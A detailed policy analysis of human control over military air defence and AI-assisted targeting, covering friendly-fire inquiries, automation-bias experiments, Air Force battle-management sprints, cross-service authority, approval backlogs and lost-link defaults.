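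A commander has to consider the two settings together. If the status is weapons tight and the mode is automatic, software determines what counts as "positively identified as hostile", so the effect of the commander's caution depends on the computer's criteria. With weapons free and a manual mode, a person takes every shot but needs very little evidence. The second arrangement has a "human in the loop", but it might be more dangerous to a passing airliner than the first.

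### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the data Aegis had recorded with what the crew remembered. Crew members had told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the recordings showed an aircraft climbing in a commercial air corridor. One operator had reported a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings contained no such reply from the airliner. He may have left the system querying transponders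 around the airport and picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

The crew sent several radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. The captain told his superiors that he intended to fire once the aircraft was within 20 nautical miles. They agreed but told him to warn it first. He let it come closer than 20 nautical miles before he authorized the launch.

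A second level of approval had added almost no protection, because the captain's superiors were judging his report of an F-14.

Fogarty's team blamed stress, a fixation on the expected attack and an unconscious distortion of the data. The displays made matters worse because the large screens didn't show altitude, so crew members had to read it from a small display and work out for themselves whether it was rising. A later explanation for the reported descent is that the airliner's track number had changed and the old number now belonged to another aircraft, which was descending. The investigation did not recommend punishing the captain, who had acted on what his crew told him.

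Aegis recorded the aircraft's height and transponder code correctly, but people had to infer from them that it was an airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) overstates what the system did. It states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The evidence fits a crew who misread the system better than one who distrusted it.

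### The Patriot losses

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen appeared to be coming straight at the battery. The crew checked for an IFF reply and got none, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

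Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world rather than those Iraq might have. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited what the crew could learn from other units. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

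Ten days later, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In his book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If that is right, the officer handed over the decision to fire without meaning to.

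In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) call the two accidents a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and established practice favoured the automatic settings.

That practice came from planning for a different kind of war. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that heavy automation suited a massive missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had misclassified one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms and nine real ones. Most flights never came near a Patriot, so this isn't an estimate of what happened, but it shows why most of a very accurate classifier's alarms can be false when aircraft far outnumber missiles.

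### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg commanded air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft was approaching the carrier to land. Its crew saw a missile leave the Gettysburg and assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone or missile. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. Rescuers picked them up.

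About a minute later, the Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18F. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The Gettysburg had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, like those the Houthis had fired at the group that night, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Nobody died or suffered a major injury.

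The Navy's report, released in December 2025, describes several failures that coincided. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, but the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the radio network American forces use to share aircraft positions, had dropped out repeatedly. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced their radar coverage until shortly before the launches. The radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble too.

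People on other ships and aircraft could have made up for some of this, but the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Its crew had missed the planning for the previous day's strikes on Yemen. During the engagement, the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information, and calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

The investigators held the captain responsible. They judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him, but accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his understanding. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) concentrates on the lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up when they think a superior is making a mistake. It doesn't mention IFF or Link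 16. TWZ quotes an officer who said that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another who said the Navy had spent more than $55 million on Aegis fixes since the incident. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that the Navy just had to train its people better.

### Trust, misreading and coordination

All three inquiries found that a crew fired at something they had wrongly identified. They need different remedies because the crews went wrong in different ways:

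| Case | Was the machine's information right? | Main failure | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Largely | The crew misread it | Displays that show whether an aircraft is climbing |
| Patriot and Tornado | No | The crew trusted a wrong classification | Narrower criteria and training on false alarms |
| Gettysburg | Some of it was missing or out of date | People didn't share what they knew | Joint practice and prompt reports of faults |

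The categories overlap, since the Tornado battery also lacked communications and the Gettysburg's crew relied on an IFF system that wasn't working. But blaming every case on too much trust in machines would lead to bad advice. If the Vincennes crew had learned to be more sceptical of Aegis, they might have paid even less attention to the correct altitude it reported.

A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner, the Tornado or the first Gettysburg jet, because people approved those shots. It might have saved the Navy pilot in Iraq, if Scharre's account is correct.

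### Software that proposes targets

Air defence software reacts to approaching objects, but newer software also searches for things to attack. The Maven Smart System, which CSIS described as the backbone of CJADC2, combines images and other intelligence, suggests targets and passes them to the people who plan strikes. By March 2026, every American combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

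American forces have used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped them strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) also says that the time to synchronize targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. The two figures probably describe different parts of the process, and neither includes the time a person spends checking a target, which is the figure that matters most for human control.

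Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, write that an Army corps used Maven to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Much of the saved labour was probably copying data from one program to another. But some of those 2,000 people might have noticed that a building on the target list was a school, and a team of 20 has far fewer chances to catch such an error.

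### When approval becomes nominal

If *n* officers review *r* proposals an hour, they have 60*n*/*r* minutes for each one. Three officers who receive 90 proposals an hour have two minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can complete only 12 an hour. They can let the other 78 wait, reject them, find more reviewers, or approve them after a glance. Approval after a glance is nominal because the officers would have approved almost anything.

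NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of Epic Fury. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer. Twenty officers working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each attack, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war. To judge whether the approvals were meaningful, Congress would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how often they refused.

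Even the refusal rate is ambiguous, because a low rate could mean the software was excellent or that nobody was checking. Commanders could find out which by slipping a few deliberately wrong proposals into an exercise.

More time doesn't help if the reviewer consults the same bad data as the software. Early in the war, American forces struck an elementary school in Minab, beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that the school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Public accounts do not establish what part AI played. An officer who checked the building against an outdated database would have found that the label matched, however long he took.

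Software could help with this kind of error. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, mentions the idea of software that automatically compares each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flags conflicts for a person to examine. This would use the computer's speed to find reasons to doubt a target, whereas most official praise for Maven is about producing targets faster.

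### Experiments on automation bias

People can also accept wrong advice even when they have time to check it. Psychologists call this automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting advice that deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct.

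Participants changed their answers about 23 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn used a model to estimate how often people switched after advice from an AI. The rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that further knowledge corrects this.

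The result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because the main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also found the task hard, which gave them good reason to take advice. They got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues addresses the first problem. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves, and only cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these cases, compared with 9 percent for the comparison group.

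Those percentages include cases in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. In a separate model restricted to wrong advice, cadets had a predicted 8.3 percent chance of following it and the public 18.2 percent. These figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often an officer will let an error through, though an online test with pictures of aircraft can't predict the rate in a real headquarters.

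Cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of all disagreements, so they must have rejected it in more than 45 percent of the disagreements where the advice was correct. A navy that worries only about automation bias could end up with officers who ignore correct warnings.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Honest information about a system's reliability is therefore more valuable, since officers may act on it.

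Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did and had much higher practice scores. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, so skill at the task probably doesn't fully explain it. None of the participants was tired, under fire or responsible for a ship. The study also didn't test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't alert them.

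The study also cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. After 500 correct proposals, an officer has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Better software makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them.

### Doctrine and official statements

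Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person starting each action. It also describes an expected future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and says automation is no replacement for human thinking.

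Officials have made simpler promises. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, as CSET quotes him. Donald Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

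The doctrine and the Pentagon's reply can both be accurate, because the doctrine concerns the future and the reply concerns the present. The reply is harder to reconcile with Cooper's "always". The Washington Times (2024) had already quoted Craig Martell, then in Stanley's job, as doubting that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision.

An unnamed official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Autonomous weapons, as the directive defines them, choose their own targets, so the official's claim is true only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop for everything it does afterwards.

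The word "select" is just as ambiguous. On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network does not autonomously select targets. But if the agents reduce 4,000 possible targets to six, and a commander approves one of the six without ever seeing the rest, the agents have made most of the selection.

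Congress has started to look at this earlier stage. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House version of the annual defense bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. The Senate version would prohibit planning attacks with AI unless people apply appropriate judgment, but it doesn't specify what that involves. Michael Horowitz, who ran the automation-bias experiments and led the directive's last revision, told NOTUS that Congress could usefully put the central role of humans into law. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

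### The case for automatic fire

Automatic fire is easiest to justify when many missiles are approaching a ship. A radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. At 250 metres per second, the missile will arrive in about 110 seconds. If eight come at once and an officer takes ten seconds to approve each shot, the last missile will be less than 8 kilometres away when the officer approves the shot at it. At 700 metres per second, they would arrive in about 39 seconds, and the officer would have time to approve only three shots.

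An officer could approve all eight together, which would solve part of the problem. But the officer would need to be confident that everything in the group is a missile, and would still have to respond within seconds. In a fast attack, the captain can best exercise judgment before the missiles appear.

Possible losses also favour firing early. Suppose a missile would kill all 300 people on a ship, and the unidentified object is either that missile or a friendly jet with two people aboard. To minimise expected deaths, the captain should fire if the chance that it is a missile exceeds 2/(2 + 300), or about 0.7 percent. If the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 49 percent. Real captains have other defences and can sometimes wait for more information, so both thresholds are too low. Still, the calculation shows why a reasonable captain might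 risk shooting down a friendly jet, and why the same readiness to fire would be disastrous near a civilian air corridor.

The Gettysburg incident tests this argument because it happened on a night of drone and missile attacks, when automatic fire would seem most useful. Friendly jets were also returning to the carrier. Removing the officer would have saved approval time but not repaired the IFF, so an automatic system with the same faulty identification data might also have fired at the jets, and sooner.

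Automatic fire can also waste missiles. Stanley told Congress that using a multi-million-dollar missile against a $20,000 drone is "a losing equation". If the ship fires its best missiles at everything that meets the criteria, an enemy can send cheap drones until the launchers are empty, then launch the main attack. The criteria therefore must specify which weapon to use and when to save it, and a captain may want to change them partway through an attack.

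Speed is a much weaker reason to automate attacks on targets ashore. There is no time to consult anyone about a missile that will arrive in 39 seconds, but a building stays in place, so there is time to consult before attacking it. Mobile missile launchers are in between, since they may drive away within minutes. A commander has to weigh the chance that a launcher escapes against the harm of hitting the wrong vehicle, and letting one launcher escape is rarely as bad as losing a ship.

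Even at sea, the captain has to make room for returning aircraft. One method is to give them a corridor where automatic fire is off. An enemy who discovers the corridor can send a missile through it, so a person has to watch it and approve each shot there.

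## Passing a mission from one domain or service to another

When an officer on a warship approves a missile shot, both the missile and the authority to fire it belong to the ship. But if the captain would rather stop the unidentified boat by jamming its satellite link, the captain may need a Space Force jammer and permission to use it from a commander they have never met.

In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), the official account of an experiment called MASH, Colonel John Ohlund says an air battle manager has no authority to execute a "space or cyber effect", meaning an action such as jamming a satellite or breaking into a network. Ohlund directs the team behind the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. He says the battle manager's job is to prepare the options for a general, and he wants computers to do that work.

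On the patrol, the airborne controller's software might offer four ways of dealing with the boat:

| Option | Who commands the forces | What the airborne controller may do |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the uncrewed aircraft low over the boat | Air component commander | Order it |
| Move the uncrewed vessel between the boat and the warship | Naval commander | Ask for it, unless the joint force commander has arranged control beforehand |
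| Jam the boat's satellite link | Space commander | Prepare a request |
| Break into the network of the boat's base ashore | Cyber commander, perhaps with approval from Washington | Prepare a request |

The software might correctly rank the cyber operation as the most effective option, but the airborne controller still couldn't order it, because the authority to use those forces comes from an order that names a particular commander.

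This has a practical reason as well as a legal one, which is that the owner of a capability often knows something the list leaves out. The jammer may be protecting a landing 200 miles away. Jamming the boat might also cut off a fishing fleet that uses the same satellite. A cyber team that breaks into a network may alert the enemy, who then closes an entry point the team was saving for something more important.

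Entering all this into the database would improve the list, although cyber units have good reasons to keep much of it off shared networks. But even with complete information, the software would be weighing one commander's landing against another commander's ship, and somebody has to be accountable for that choice. A joint force commander may let software make some of these choices, but the software doesn't gain that authority just because its list is complete.

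### Supported and supporting commanders

American joint doctrine handles many missions that pass between domains or services through the support relationship, in which the helping force keeps its own commander. A common superior, called the establishing authority, names one commander as supported and one or more others as supporting. The supported commander gives general direction for the help, including its targets or objectives, when it starts and how long it lasts. The supporting commander decides which forces and methods to use, and must tell the establishing authority if they can't meet the need.

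For the patrol, the joint force commander might designate the naval commander as the supported commander and the space commander as the supporting commander. The naval commander could then ask the space commander to jam the boat's link from 14:00 to 14:20. The space commander would choose the jammer and its crew.

Commands with worldwide responsibilities also help each other. Cyber Command and Space Command, for example, provide Special Operations Command with intelligence and networking (DOD News, 2025). In a regional campaign, the air component commander usually has to incorporate Air Force units that belong to Cyber Command or Strategic Command, so the U.S. Air Force calls for command relationships that define the commander's role in directing them. Staff writing such orders can start from the sample directive for establishing a land commander in *JP 3-31*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's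 publication on land operations.

A supporting commander may be helping several people at once. In a 2025 thesis summarized in Air University's *Command Relationships in JADO*, Major Salvatore Corrado argues that current doctrine gives supporting commanders no authority to reprioritize those efforts. If the jammer is protecting an air raid when the boat turns towards the warship, the space commander has to ask a superior before switching the jammer, which can be slow. Corrado would let supporting commanders change priorities as the battle changes, and let tactical commanders combine domains locally.

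This would save time but put the raid's aircrews at risk, because they have planned on the jamming and might not learn that it's gone until an enemy radar detects them. The joint force commander could reduce that risk by ranking the likely claims on the jammer in advance. For example, a ship under attack might outrank a raid that hasn't yet crossed the coast. The space commander could then warn the raid's commander and switch the jammer without asking.

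It can also take time to find the right person to ask. According to the Alliance for Fort Gordon's *Cyber Joint Inter-Agency Task Forces* (2025), the Army reaches cyber capabilities through a limited number of liaison officers, with long lead times. When it needs help from other agencies, people build the relationships as they go and usually lose them after the mission. A paper carried by Inside Defense argues that working across domains demands more effort from establishing authorities, who have to set priorities, allocate resources and synchronize actions as well as name the supporting commanders.

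### DASH and MASH

Since 2025, the Air Force has run a series of sprints called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test software that prepares options. Software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for a step in battle management, while battle managers try the tools and tell the developers what is wrong. The first sprint, in April 2025, dealt with recognizing things a commander could act on, which can be friendly units, hostile units or events, according to Breaking Defense. The Air Force claimed the software made this planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

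Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* covers the second sprint, DASH 2, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) covers the third. Six companies and a team of military programmers took part in each sprint and in MASH, which joined several tools together. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds the human planning time for DASH 2.

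| | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) | MASH (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's task | Match weapons to targets | Build a course of action, with supporting forces and timing | Find possible actions, match forces to them and build courses of action |
| Operators | Air Force battle managers | American, Canadian and British personnel | Air Force and Space Force personnel |
| Comparison | Human-only teams against teams with software | Human options against software's options | One team's work a week earlier against its work with the tool |
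| Time without software | About 16 minutes for three options | About 19 minutes | 50 to 60 minutes for one task |
| Time with software | Under ten seconds for recommendations | Under one minute | Five or six tasks in about the same time |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as human-only teams | More than people produced, from at least one tool | No ratio given |
| Share judged valid | About 70 percent for one tool; errors similar to people's overall | 97 percent for the best tool, 48 percent for people | No share given |

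The Air Force sponsored these experiments and produced the figures, which measure recommendations, not transfers of authority. Henley, who writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff, does not report how long a request takes to reach another service's commander and come back approved.

Officials gave different figures for how much faster the software was than people in DASH 2. Major General Robert Claude said it produced ten options in about eight seconds, which is 120 times faster than the people for a set of options and 400 times faster per option. Ohlund put it at sixteen times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. They may have been describing different tools or tasks. The software was clearly faster, but none of these multiples is reliable enough for planning.

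Claude was also more cautious about quality. Some of the options weren't viable, and the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for cloudy weather. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. Even if 70 percent of those were valid, about 90 per problem would be bad, and a tired officer might pick one.

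The most impressive result, 97 versus 48 percent in DASH 3, compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Organizers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Everyone used unclassified stand-ins for real performance data, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand. The software handled one of the 13 steps needed for an executable plan, and no tool was ready for operational use. Organizers had to introduce weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include it. Since weather was Claude's example of what went wrong in DASH 2, DASH 3 is weak evidence that developers had fixed the problem.

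MASH came closer to a real transfer between services because Space Force personnel worked as operators alongside the Air Force's battle managers. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between tools from different companies. Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, reported the gain shown in the table. His team had a week's more practice by then, and the developers had been improving the tools, so the software may not account for all of the gain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still under way. Putting both services in one room also removes a difficulty that the patrol would face, because battle managers can ask Space Force operators questions in person.

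The squadron that hosts these sprints also ran a larger exercise, Capstone 2025, at Nellis Air Force Base in November 2025. It included people from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps and from four allied countries. They replanned missions after events such as airfield closures and assigned weapons to targets that appeared at short notice. According to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*, part of the work was getting the Maven Smart System to accept messages and data formats from different services. This matters when a mission passes between services because a ship, for example, can't act on a position that its software can't read. DefenseScoop doesn't report how long approvals took.

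In a later DASH, which the Air Force announced in September 2026, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Major Erik Murdock of the Space Force as saying that integration "happens naturally" when a joint team has common objectives and shared tools. That is plausible for one crew with one leader, but two headquarters with different superiors may not share objectives or agree on who decides. Elizabeth Frost, the research laboratory's lead, said its data confirmed that battle managers face the same basic mental challenges in every domain. Even if she is right, officers from the two services can reason identically and still have different authority.

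### What goes wrong at a crossing

Even a perfect option can fail when one service passes it to another. The patrol could run into at least four faults that would be rarer within a single unit.

Each commander may think that the other is responsible for approving the mission. For example, the naval commander asks the space commander to jam the boat's link and assumes that the space staff will check who else uses the satellite. The space staff assume that the navy has already checked. The crew start jamming without anyone having checked, and a clinic on a nearby island loses its connection. The same confusion could also prevent the jamming if each headquarters waited for the other to approve it.

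The patrol order can prevent this by naming the post that approves each kind of action. A request should also list the checks already made. "The naval commander approves" is too vague, because the commander may have approved stopping the boat without considering the satellite.

The facts behind an approval can also change before the crew receive it. At 14:00, the space commander approves 20 minutes of jamming because the boat is heading for the warship and no other ship is nearby. The message passes through two headquarters and reaches the jammer crew at 14:12. By then the boat has turned away and a ferry has come within range. The crew cannot see the sea and their approval is still valid, so they have no reason to hesitate.

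A time limit wouldn't have helped here, because the approval still had eight minutes left. It would be safer to send the conditions with the approval, such as "while the boat is closing on the warship and no other vessel is within ten miles", and to name someone who can see whether those conditions still hold. On the patrol, that would be the airborne controller. The crew would call the controller just before they started, which would take perhaps 20 seconds.

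A third fault can occur when the two sides follow different rules. The aircraft's crew may label a boat "hostile" if it belongs to the enemy, while the warship may fire only at a boat that is attacking or about to attack. If the aircraft's crew passes on only the word "hostile", the ship's officer could think they judged the boat to be attacking or about to attack, when they made no such judgment. The rules may differ even more between allied crews, because each country keeps its own law and rules of engagement.

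Two services can use compatible data formats and still mean different things by the same word. Compatible formats may even make the difference harder to notice, because the word appears in the correct box on the officer's screen. The sender should attach the evidence, for example "hull matches an enemy patrol boat, no weapon seen". In the DASH experiment announced in September, organizers changed the rules of engagement partway through. They could test for this problem by changing the rules for one service but not the other.

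Finally, one package can hide several decisions. MASH's last tool took a force already matched to an action and added whatever else it needed. In Ohlund's example from DASH 3, a bomber might need cyber support, surveillance, refuelling and attacks on air defences. For the patrol, a general might approve "Option B: stop the boat" without noticing that it takes a tanker aircraft away from three fighters waiting for fuel. The same package pulls the jammer from the air raid and has the warship fire a warning shot. The general may not have the authority to approve some of these actions.

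Software could display each decision separately, with its owner's name, and hold back the parts of the plan that depend on an owner who hasn't answered. This would take longer, and one refusal might make the whole plan unworkable, so the display should also show which parts the plan can do without.

### The approval queue

All these checks take time, and faster software increases their number. If one approver receives 20 proposals an hour and each needs four minutes of review, the approver can properly review only 15 of them in that hour.

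If the approver takes the proposals in order, the backlog grows by 20 minutes of work every hour. After half an hour, a new proposal waits ten minutes, and by the end of the six-hour patrol, it waits two hours. If the facts behind a proposal are good for only ten minutes, every proposal that arrives after the first half hour will be out of date before the approver opens it. Taking the newest first works better, because 15 proposals an hour get a timely review. The other five expire regardless of how important they are.

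The approver could also cut the time spent on each proposal from four minutes to three, which would be just enough to clear the queue, but that would be a step towards nominal approval. The approver would probably save that minute on the check that hardly ever finds anything, such as looking for a ferry.

There are better remedies, again with invented figures:

| Remedy | Review work per hour | Approvers' time per hour | Main weakness |
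|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 minutes | 60 minutes | The backlog grows |
| A second approver, with five-minute reviews so that the two can consult | 100 minutes | 120 minutes | The two may promise the same jammer to different people |
| Software sends only its best 12 proposals | 48 minutes | 60 minutes | Nobody sees the other eight |
| The battle manager decides eight routine proposals | 48 minutes | 60 minutes | The battle manager gets up to 32 minutes of extra work |

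A second approver helps only if that person holds the right authority. Ten more officers on the naval staff couldn't approve the use of a space jammer, and an operation that needs the defense secretary's approval can't go to whichever officer is free. Averages also don't show the delays that bursts of proposals cause. If ten proposals arrive together when the boat turns, two approvers who take five minutes over each won't start the last two proposals until 20 minutes later.

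Sending fewer proposals has the smallest downside, and with output like that of DASH 2 it is unavoidable. Reviewing 300 options for a single problem would take 50 minutes, even at ten seconds each. The risk is that the software's ranking in effect becomes the decision. An approver could guard against this by examining one randomly chosen rejected proposal an hour, which would add four minutes to the 48 minutes of review. Bundling proposals doesn't reduce the work, because five packages of four decisions each still need 80 minutes of review.

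Wider delegation is the most far-reaching option, since the battle manager could approve some requests without sending them to anyone else. The Mitchell Institute points to Marine Corps doctrine, in which authority moves to subordinate leaders when central direction becomes impractical. A two-hour backlog at the approver arguably meets that condition. But the battle manager can't take over the space commander's authority unless the space commander or a superior delegates it.

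The owner will probably want narrow terms. The U.S. Air Force criticizes commanders who delegate through a list of conditional permissions ("if this happens, you may do that") and wants subordinates to have more latitude. That latitude is reasonable within one service, where the commander has often trained with the subordinates, but the space commander may never have met the airborne controller. One battle manager in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. For someone in his position, a short list of conditional permissions may be the safest form of delegation.

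The patrol's commander could start by shortening the list, then delegate actions that are easy to undo, such as turning a camera or moving the uncrewed vessel half a mile. Extra approvers would be most useful for jamming, cyber operations and weapons. The commander also has to decide what happens to a proposal that nobody reviews in time. If it lapses, the patrol may miss a chance to stop the boat. If it goes ahead unless someone objects, the software will act without review most often when the approvers are busiest.

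## What happens to authority when communications fail

If the data link to an uncrewed vehicle fails, nobody can approve, refuse or correct anything it does. A proposal on the patrol might wait two hours for an approver, but someone could still approve it. A lost link therefore hands authority from a person to a machine without anyone ordering it, and the machine has only the authority that people delegated beforehand.

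The patrol's orders don't yet cover a lost link. They require the uncrewed vessel to alert its operator to certain events, such as the boat turning towards the warship. Without a link the alert can't reach the operator, so the vessel needs a second instruction for each event, to follow when the link is down. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026) describes adversaries organized specifically to disrupt American communications and decisions. If this is right, planners should expect to lose links routinely.

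### Continue, hold, return or stop

A lost-link default is the action a machine takes when its connection fails. The main choices are to continue the task, hold position, return to an agreed place or end the task. Each can do harm:

| Default | Aircraft | Vessel | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Flies into airspace that has closed since takeoff | Follows the boat into a crowded anchorage | Hits a boat whose crew have surrendered |
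| Hold position | Circles in other aircraft's way until fuel runs low | Sits in the path of other vessels, where an enemy can board it | A launcher stays silent during an attack; most missiles in flight can't wait |
| Return | Crosses other aircraft's routes and may lead an enemy to its base | Makes a long passage with no human lookout | Few missiles can return; an armed aircraft may carry its weapon over friendly forces |
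| End the task | Lands or ditches, and may be lost | Stops its engine and drifts | The missile destroys itself and the target escapes |

An aircraft that loses its link can't hold position indefinitely, because it will run out of fuel. A sensible default is therefore a sequence, such as circling for 15 minutes and then flying home. Many links fail for only a few seconds, so an aircraft that turned for home at every dropout would never finish a search. If it waited an hour, though, it might not have enough fuel to return.

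Returning also depends on equipment that may have failed along with the link. The Nogales aircraft followed its lost-link route but had no program for restarting its engine. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland and didn't turn back. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control from another station. The Navy blamed a software fault. An enemy can also jam satellite navigation along with the link, which may leave the aircraft unable to navigate home.

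### Directive 3000.09 on lost communications

The directive doesn't apply to the patrol's original aircraft and vessel because they are unarmed. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not select and engage new targets by themselves.

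The 2023 version has no such clause. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, discusses the changes he considers most significant and does not mention the omission. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, so his silence is some evidence that the change was minor.

Most of the old rule survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which may engage only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not it has a link. A weapon whose software was meant to start choosing targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior review. Senior officials could also approve exceptions under the 2012 version. In 2023, however, designers lost a plain instruction they could test a weapon against.

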